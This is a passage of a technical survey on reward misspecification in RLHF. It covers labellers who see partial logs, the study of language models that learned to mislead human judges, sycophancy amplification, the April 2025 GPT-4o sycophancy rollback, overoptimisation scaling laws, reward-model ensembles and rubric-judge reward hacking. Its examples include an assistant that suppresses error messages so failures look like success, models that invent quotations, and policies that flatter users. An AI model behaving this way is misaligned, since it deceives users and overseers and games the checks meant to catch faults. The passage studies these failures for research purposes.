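Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best play. *SP3O* (2026) notes the same assumption in the regret model and proposes a compromise that requires people to know less about how a situation will unfold. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots and argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining where it will lead and comparing that with the best alternative. If so, a reward model may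 give points to a promising first line even if the rest of the answer is poor.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

People who judge by the right standard can still mislabel behaviour they can't see. For example, a software assistant may run dozens of commands in the background and show the user a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the labels come from people who see only such a log.

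In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a hidden failure subtracts 3 more points than an open one because people dislike it more.

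The log after a hidden failure is identical to the log after stopping. Suppose a labeller who sees this log thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 3 = −7, so the labeller rates the log at 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −1. The labeller can recognise an open failure and rates it at its true value of −4.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Fitness | Average rating from the log |
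|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Installs the package with normal messages | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs the package with errors suppressed | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The labels favour suppressing errors, although the same labeller would give the top rank to an installation that leaves errors visible if shown everything. The assistant can hide failures without intending to deceive, because hiding them scores highest. More labels based on the same logs wouldn't help, because the learned reward R already predicts the ratings exactly.

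The labels favour the open installation when the labeller is more than 62.5 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure. But this suspicion can also do harm. If the installation works only one time in five, the best policy is to stop, but a labeller who is 70 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure rates stopping at −4.6. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the installation openly, which has a fitness of −1, while stopping has a fitness of 1.

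Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, meaning that a policy gives up fitness to make a better impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever labels of this kind lead to the wrong policy. How good a policy looks equals its fitness plus the average amount by which people overrate its behaviour, minus the average amount by which they underrate it. So if the trained policy looks better than the best policy but has lower fitness, people must overrate it more, or underrate it less, than they do the best policy. The proof assumes that each course of events always produces the same log.

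Modelling the labeller's beliefs when fitting the reward can help, but it does not always work. In four simulated settings, standard training never found the best policy. A version given the labeller's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. The labels could therefore determine only the average reward of the two cases, and a reward that favoured suppression fitted them as well as the true one.

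The remedy also requires someone to write down what each labeller believes about events they can't see, and these beliefs vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues present the remedy as a proof of concept. They also calculate that the problem disappears if the labeller knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but few labellers do.

### Approval without correctness

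The software assistant is a thought experiment, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in people who judged the output of real language models. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding challenge, and the program counted as correct if it passed all its hidden tests, 34 on average.

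They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. For the coding task, R was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

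The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. Each question came with output from the model either before or after training, and the judges didn't know which. They had three minutes to assess an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes to assess a program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
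|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote more varied tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The model's wrong programs tended to pass every test a judge wrote and to be harder to read, and its wrong answers to questions about passages came with invented quotations and consistent arguments. When the researchers trained a model on correctness instead of approval, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people much less often.

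These results became a standard example of training that makes answers look better without making them more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF.

That interpretation now looks too strong. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored the question, the two answers and the model's argument without receiving the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged this shortened text insufficient to settle the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. In their reruns, the trained model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 per cent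 of the time.

They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and asked that model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50. When they went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as R rose.

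Wen and colleagues' first author defended the missing passage by arguing that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Their own evidence is also limited, because they did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, and they changed the model and the prompt along with the passages. They found that the coding setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to check.

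The human judgements in the original study still validly measure how those models affected those judges. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the experiment removed most of what training could have used to make the models more accurate. A reward model that never sees the passage, like a labeller who sees only the log, can reward an argument for sounding right, and a policy that can't find the right answer can still learn to sound right. Developers can avoid this on a reading test by supplying the passage, but it is much harder to avoid on tasks where nobody has the time or knowledge to check the answer.

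### When labels favour agreement

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewards based on human approval give a policy some incentive to mislead. One well-studied form of misleading is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user believes or implies even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes sycophancy more common.

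When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some possible answers agree and the others correct the user. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each answer by e^(R/β), so the share of agreeing answers rises exactly when their average weight is higher than that of the correcting answers.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one value of R and all correcting answers have another. If the reference policy agrees 20 per cent of the time and R is 1 point higher for agreement, the trained policy agrees 40 per cent of the time at β = 1. If R is 3 points higher, it agrees 83 per cent of the time. The change is much smaller when the reference policy almost always corrects the user. If it agrees once in a thousand answers, a 1-point difference raises this to less than three in a thousand. The model is therefore partly protected from this effect on facts it knew well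 before this stage of training.

The condition depends on the average of e^(R/β), not the average of R, so a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose all correcting answers have R = 2, while the most charming tenth of agreeing answers have R = 5 and the rest have R = 0, for an average of 0.5. With β = 2, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20 to 16 per cent. With β = 1, which is stronger training, it raises the share to 35 per cent. A developer who saw sycophancy fall at a high β could therefore see it rise at a lower β with the same R.

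Optimisation amplifies R's bias towards agreement but doesn't create it. If R comes from a strict check, such as a proof checker, a bias towards agreement would be a fault in the check. If R comes from human comparisons, Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who made the comparisons. In their computational experiments, R often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and this shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from R, just large enough to prevent sycophancy from rising above the level of the reference policy. Subject to that limit, the trained policy stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. Applying the penalty requires knowing when a user's belief is false, which a hurried labeller may not know.

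### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become very sycophantic. Lambert recalls that when one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

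OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail on training and testing.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and the user feedback probably amplified the shift because users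 sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The thumbs signal can push training towards flattery even when the main signal is not at fault. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. The frank answer has the higher combined score only if the thumbs signal has less than a quarter of the total weight. Above a quarter, training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, so nobody outside the company can check how close the real case came to this.

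Before the release, the company ran its usual offline evaluations and A/B test. The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release to get a feel for it, were less comfortable, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company did have researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

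The company had good scores but an uneasy impression of the update, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". By the evening of Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

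The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied largely on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, users' immediate reactions. By that standard, the update may even have been an improvement. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but not whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted. The expert testers were fewer and their feedback was vaguer, but they did assess this.

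This account comes entirely from the company, which published no figures and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it does not establish that user feedback alone caused the sycophancy. The case still shows that a team with several kinds of evaluation can release a model that fails the team's own standard when most of those evaluations have the same gap.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a rough measure or a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

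The volunteers will help only if the company asks them something other than whether they like the model. Asking users about last week's advice, once they know how it turned out, would measure fitness better than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given a few seconds after reading the answer.

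## Optimising against a small reward model while a large one keeps score

Human judgements are too expensive for researchers to track a policy's fitness throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and defined fitness as its score. The experiment otherwise follows RLHF, with the gold model picking the better answer in each pair. The researchers fit a much smaller reward model, R, to these labels and optimise a policy against R alone. The gold model also scores the policy's answers, but the researchers don't use those scores to train it.

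The experiment leaves out all faults in human judgement, such as a taste for flattery, because the gold model's preferences define fitness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold model is also a neural network of the same family as the small ones, so R may imitate it more easily than it would imitate people. The curves therefore measure only how far R departs from the gold model that produced its labels.

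### The curves of 2022

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the small reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and answered everyday written instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

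They optimised against R in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest R. Nothing is learned, but the output changes, and its KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain in fitness:

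best-of-n: gain in F = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in F = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast fitness rises at first and β sets how strongly it bends back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these values:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
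| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 |

Fitness peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Overoptimisation is the stretch beyond the peak, where learned reward still rises while fitness falls. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n sampling loses all the gain only when n is very large. If β were half as large, the peak would move to d = 4 and the gain there would double to 2.

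Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000 well. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward itself, and so none for the reward error.

Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β fell as the models grew. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised fitness substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise it.

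Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with higher fitness than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. But its fitness peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its learned reward and its fitness was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and far more before the gain began to shrink. Much of the change in a policy during training is unrelated to reward, so a KL divergence of 10 doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Plotting the large model's score against the small model's made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

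They also tried the KL penalty, and it acted like stopping early. At any given divergence, the penalised policy had a higher learned reward but no higher fitness. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It doesn't contradict the five-task comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a penalty turned a loss into a gain, because that comparison didn't test the penalty against early stopping.

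### Why fitness falls instead of levelling off

Noise in R is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose R equals F plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Among answers with a high R, on average half of the excess comes from F and half from error, so F keeps rising with R, but only half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, R may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

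Heavy-tailed errors can also undo the gain when there is no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for a close relative of best-of-n, in which the policy gives only answers whose R exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of F and have sufficiently heavier tails than F, average fitness returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Independent errors can't push it lower, because that would require R to overrate answers that are worse than average.

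Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They point out that the fitness of best-of-n depends only on the average quality of answers at each percentile of R. As n grows, the chosen answer moves towards the top percentile, so fitness must eventually fall if the answers with the highest R are worse than those a little lower down.

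They also present a theorem that fitness, plotted against n, has at most one turning point, so a developer who finds a peak need not look for another. They state the theorem for any bounded F, but it also requires that average fitness turn at most once across the percentiles of R. If average fitness rises, falls and rises again across those percentiles, fitness under best-of-n can do the same as n grows.

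Their method for finding the peak requires true scores for a sample of answers. They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution. The resulting policy is very close to the one that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce, so a developer could look for the best optimisation strength without training a new policy for each setting.

### How much fitness the labels can pay for

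Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a fitness drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer in the pool relevant with probability p. Annotators have compared M pairs of answers, chosen without regard to fitness. A policy sees the labels and the relevant answers and picks one. The reference policy picks without any information about fitness, so it averages μ. If K is the limit on the KL divergence between the two policies, then

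gain in F ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof handles K and M separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality. For any t above zero, the average of t × (F − μ) under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(F − μ)) under the reference policy. The reference policy's choices are ordinary draws from the normal distribution, so that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

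gain in F ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof bounds the effect of M by counting answers. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others adds nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the relevant labelled answers, or an unlabelled one if all of those are below average. The expected maximum of N independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and counting the unlabelled fallback as one extra draw gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument doesn't depend on a reward model, so no way of fitting R can beat the limit.

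If p = 0.01, then with 600 labels 2pM is 12 and the limit on the gain is σ√(2 log 13), or 2.26σ. With 500 times as many labels (300,000), 2pM is 6,000 and the limit is 4.17σ, less than twice as high. Doubling the 600-label limit would take about 1.4 million labels.

The two halves of the formula also imply a sensible limit on divergence, because once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the bound. The limit is 2.6 with 600 labels (equivalent to best-of-34) and 8.7 with 300,000 (best-of-16,000), so the useful number of candidates in best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. A developer can't calculate the limit for a real chatbot, though, because it depends on p, an idealised measure of how far labels carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody knows its value there.

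Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the upper limit by using the labels to compare every pair in a small set of answers, instead of spreading them over many. Random errors in the labels, as in the Bradley–Terry model, reduce this constant but don't change the upper limit.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained ten reward models along the way for each setting. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest fitness that best-of-n reached for each reward model. They repeated the test, again without training a policy, by reweighting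 the same answers to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

The table gives the share of the variation in peak fitness that each formula explained in the best-of-n runs with the smallest reward model. Each formula had two free coefficients.

| Gain grows with | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

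The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They don't separate √(log M) from log M for the smallest reward model. With clean labels, √(log M) fit better for the two larger reward models by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, 33.6 per cent of which differed from the clean ones, log M fit slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the √(log M) law shows clearly. The two curves have almost the same shape over the range tested, with a straight line in log M never differing from √(log M) by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. The law held up reasonably well even though it assumes normally distributed gold scores and the scores in the data were visibly skewed.

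### Uncertainty alone does not open the gap

One step in the proof that a policy can come close to the limit has consequences well beyond that model. It concerns the posterior mean of fitness. Take every way that F could be, weight each by how plausible it is given the labels, and average. Suppose R gives each answer exactly this average. Now consider any policy that chooses answers using only the labels, the prompt and chance, where the prompt itself carries no information about which answers are good. Given the labels, the policy picks answer i with some probability, and the average fitness of answer i is R(i). Therefore

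expected F = average over labels of [sum over i of P(pick i) × R(i)] = expected R

The policy's reward error is zero on average, however strongly it maximises R. The winner's curse disappears because the posterior mean already discounts each answer for the chance that its good record was luck.

An example shows how much this matters. Let F vary among answers with a standard deviation of 1. For 99 per cent of answers, the estimate from the labels is exactly right. The other 1 per cent are in a style that the labels hardly cover, and for these the raw estimate is F plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. One reward model uses the raw estimates. The other uses the posterior mean, which leaves the common answers alone and divides the estimates for the rare ones by 101, the ratio of their total variance to the variance of F. These are the average fitnesses of the chosen answers:

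| Candidates | R is the raw estimate | R is the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 candidates, choosing by the raw estimate almost always gives a rare answer, with an average R of about 15 and hardly any fitness. Choosing by the posterior mean keeps improving fitness. Both reward models have the same labels and are equally uncertain about the rare answers, so uncertainty can't explain why fitness falls with the raw estimate. The raw R is a wrong estimate of what the labels imply, and optimisation selects the answers for which it is most wrong.

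The same reasoning applies to the curves from 2022. If R were the posterior mean, relaxing the limit on divergence could only raise the highest achievable R, and fitness would rise with it and then level off. A fall in fitness is therefore evidence that the trained reward model is not a posterior mean, as expected, since the usual fitting procedure doesn't try to compute one.

The identity holds on average over everything that F might be, so R can still be badly wrong in a particular case. It also requires the right prior beliefs and model of how labels arise. A wrong model of the labels led the assistant to hide its error messages and the agent to stay forever at an instrumental goal.

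Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute the problem instead to the policy's shift away from the labelled answers and the uncertainty that results. They train the policy pessimistically, against an adversarial reward function that must fit the labels reasonably well but otherwise gives the policy as low a reward as possible. The resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose answers the labels cover well, whatever F is.

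Their simplest example has three answers with fitness 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label marking the first as better than the second. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, drives the second answer's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between the first and third. Adding a term that makes the policy imitate the preferred answer moves the remaining probability to the first. In their analysis, a KL penalty changes only the size of the training signal from each comparison, while the imitation term can also change its direction.

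A posterior mean gives the best average result when the prior is right. Pessimism protects someone who doesn't trust any prior, but it lowers fitness whenever an unfamiliar answer would have been good.

### What ensembles can correct

Nobody can compute the posterior mean of a neural reward model exactly, so researchers have tried using an ensemble of several reward models, which takes less computation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same labels, differing only in their random seeds, and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters as F. In some runs they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

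In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, using the lowest score or the variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Fitness at the end of the run was higher than with the average single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also took a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced fitness considerably.

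The rare answers in the example above suggest why the mean did worse. Averaging five independent estimates would reduce an error of 10 to about 4.5, which is still far too large for best-of-1,000. Subtracting the variance lowers the scores of only the answers on which the models disagree, so it roughly substitutes for the discount in a posterior mean.

An ensemble helps only if its models disagree where they are wrong. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons to study ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two from different starting models chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed starting models resisted overoptimisation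 better than ensembles built on one, and both did better than a single reward model.

Some faults survived in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models gave those outputs high scores, so combining them did not prevent the faults. Ensembles handle random label errors, like those in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, better than a habit that all the labelled data encourage.

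Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that checks within an ensemble cannot find an error that all its members share. Each member's score for an answer is the answer's fitness plus that member's error, so adding any quantity h to the fitness and subtracting h from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves every score and every disagreement the same. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

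Shared errors also limit what averaging can achieve. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.6, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand to less than 1.7. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a real group of four was equivalent to about 1.5. That estimate may be too low, because they used another learned model as the reference for measuring errors, and they show that noise in the reference is indistinguishable from an error the whole group shares.

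In a small test, reward models chose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where a correct answer is easy to check. Averaging the scores of five models instead of using one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated quality. None of the five other ways tested of using the scores chose better answers than the mean. The model writing the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time, so the test had little room to show a difference.

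### Limits on divergence and fresh labels

Optimising less is an alternative to improving the estimates. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence limit that grows with log(pM), but their figures come from best-of-n and reweighting. Reinforcement learning adds divergence through changes that don't affect reward, so the same limit would probably stop it too soon. A limit on learned reward might carry over better, because the two methods looked much more alike on that scale.

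A developer can also collect labels in several rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if a developer splits a reinforcement learning run into k equal stretches and fits a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up, the final fitness rises by β × d × log k. The new labels correct the errors that bend the curve down, as the later labels did in the FoodLava maze, but they don't change α, which reflects ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the formula can't hold for very large k.

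Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, a reward fixed in advance would need an impractical amount of information to be safe. The agent in their model knows its environment perfectly and maximises an R that scores only outcomes. The designer wrote R without knowing which outcomes the agent would be able to bring about, so R has to single out a good outcome in whichever set turns out to be attainable. The number of bits of information about F that R must contain is therefore at least

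(1 / highest chance that any one outcome is attainable) × (bits needed to single out a good outcome)

The second factor is the KL divergence between two coin flips. One coin's chance of heads is the fitness that counts as safe, and the other's is roughly the fitness that comes from optimising an arbitrary reward. If those are 0.5 and 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one in a million chance of being attainable, R then needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so a designer with no other information would need at least 4 million labels. For a software agent running an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures, perhaps terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

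Their bound holds even if R is a posterior mean. Expected R then equals expected F for the policy the agent chooses, but both are low. R underrates the policy of leaving things alone because the environment already reflects what people want, and R was written without knowledge of the environment. This violates the identity's condition that the situation carries no information about fitness. Random behaviour is harmless in their model because causing a disaster takes skill.

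The size of the bound depends on how far preferences generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the fitness of one outcome reveals nothing about the fitness of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share the same fitness, and argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. Their argument seems too pessimistic for many tasks. If people care mainly about broad features, such as whether the lights stay on, the groups are large and an agent can nearly always reach a good one. The first factor then falls towards 1, and the bound to a few bits.

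Marklund and colleagues also prove that mild optimisation can help. With any amount of information, however small, optimising some reward function to some strength beats the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that reward function or strength. The researchers suggest updating the reward as the agent works, since their bound applies only to a reward fixed before the agent has learned about its environment.

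## Training against rubrics graded by language models

A reward model condenses everything about an answer into one number, without reasons. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many developers now train against a rubric instead, which is a written list of criteria for one particular prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. A language model acting as judge reads the answer and marks which criteria hold. The reward is

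R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

where faults count by the size of their weight, so R runs from 0 to 1.

Training sets contain thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, includes a prompt that gives the model a question and a reference answer and asks for criteria in four classes: essential, important, optional and pitfall.

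### Judge error and rubric error

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn at home, and the rubric has three criteria:

- says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes (weight 5)
- says to cover it with a clean, non-stick dressing (weight 3)
- names at least two signs that call for a doctor (weight 2)

One answer says to rinse the burn, cover it with a clean non-stick dressing and see a doctor if it gets worse. It meets only the criterion about the dressing, so its correct score is 0.3. A lenient judge might give it 1.0, because it also mentions rinsing and seeing a doctor. Another answer meets all three criteria and then recommends rubbing butter into the burn, which is harmful. Even a perfect judge would give this answer 1.0, because no criterion mentions butter.

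If C is the score from a faultless application of the rubric, the error in the reward has two parts:

R − F = (R − C) + (C − F)

R − C is the judge's error. C − F is the rubric's error, from whatever the rubric omits or gets wrong. If the vague answer's fitness is 0.3, all of its error of 0.7 comes from the judge. If the butter answer's fitness is 0.2, all of its error of 0.8 comes from the rubric. A better judge would therefore correct the vague answer's score but not the butter answer's, which needs an extra criterion in the rubric.

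### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) estimated the two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts with machine-written rubrics. In each domain, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in one run, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in another. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers by the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. On the model's answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

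Since the panel and the training judge used the same rubric, any gap between their scores comes from how they applied it. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

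The share could rise even if the policy wasn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once a policy has learned to meet the criteria it can, few real gains remain, and the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, are better evidence. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

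Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type:

- In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two items when the criterion asked for three.
- In 35 per cent, it credited something that the answer only implied or left without the required support.
- In 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

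The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

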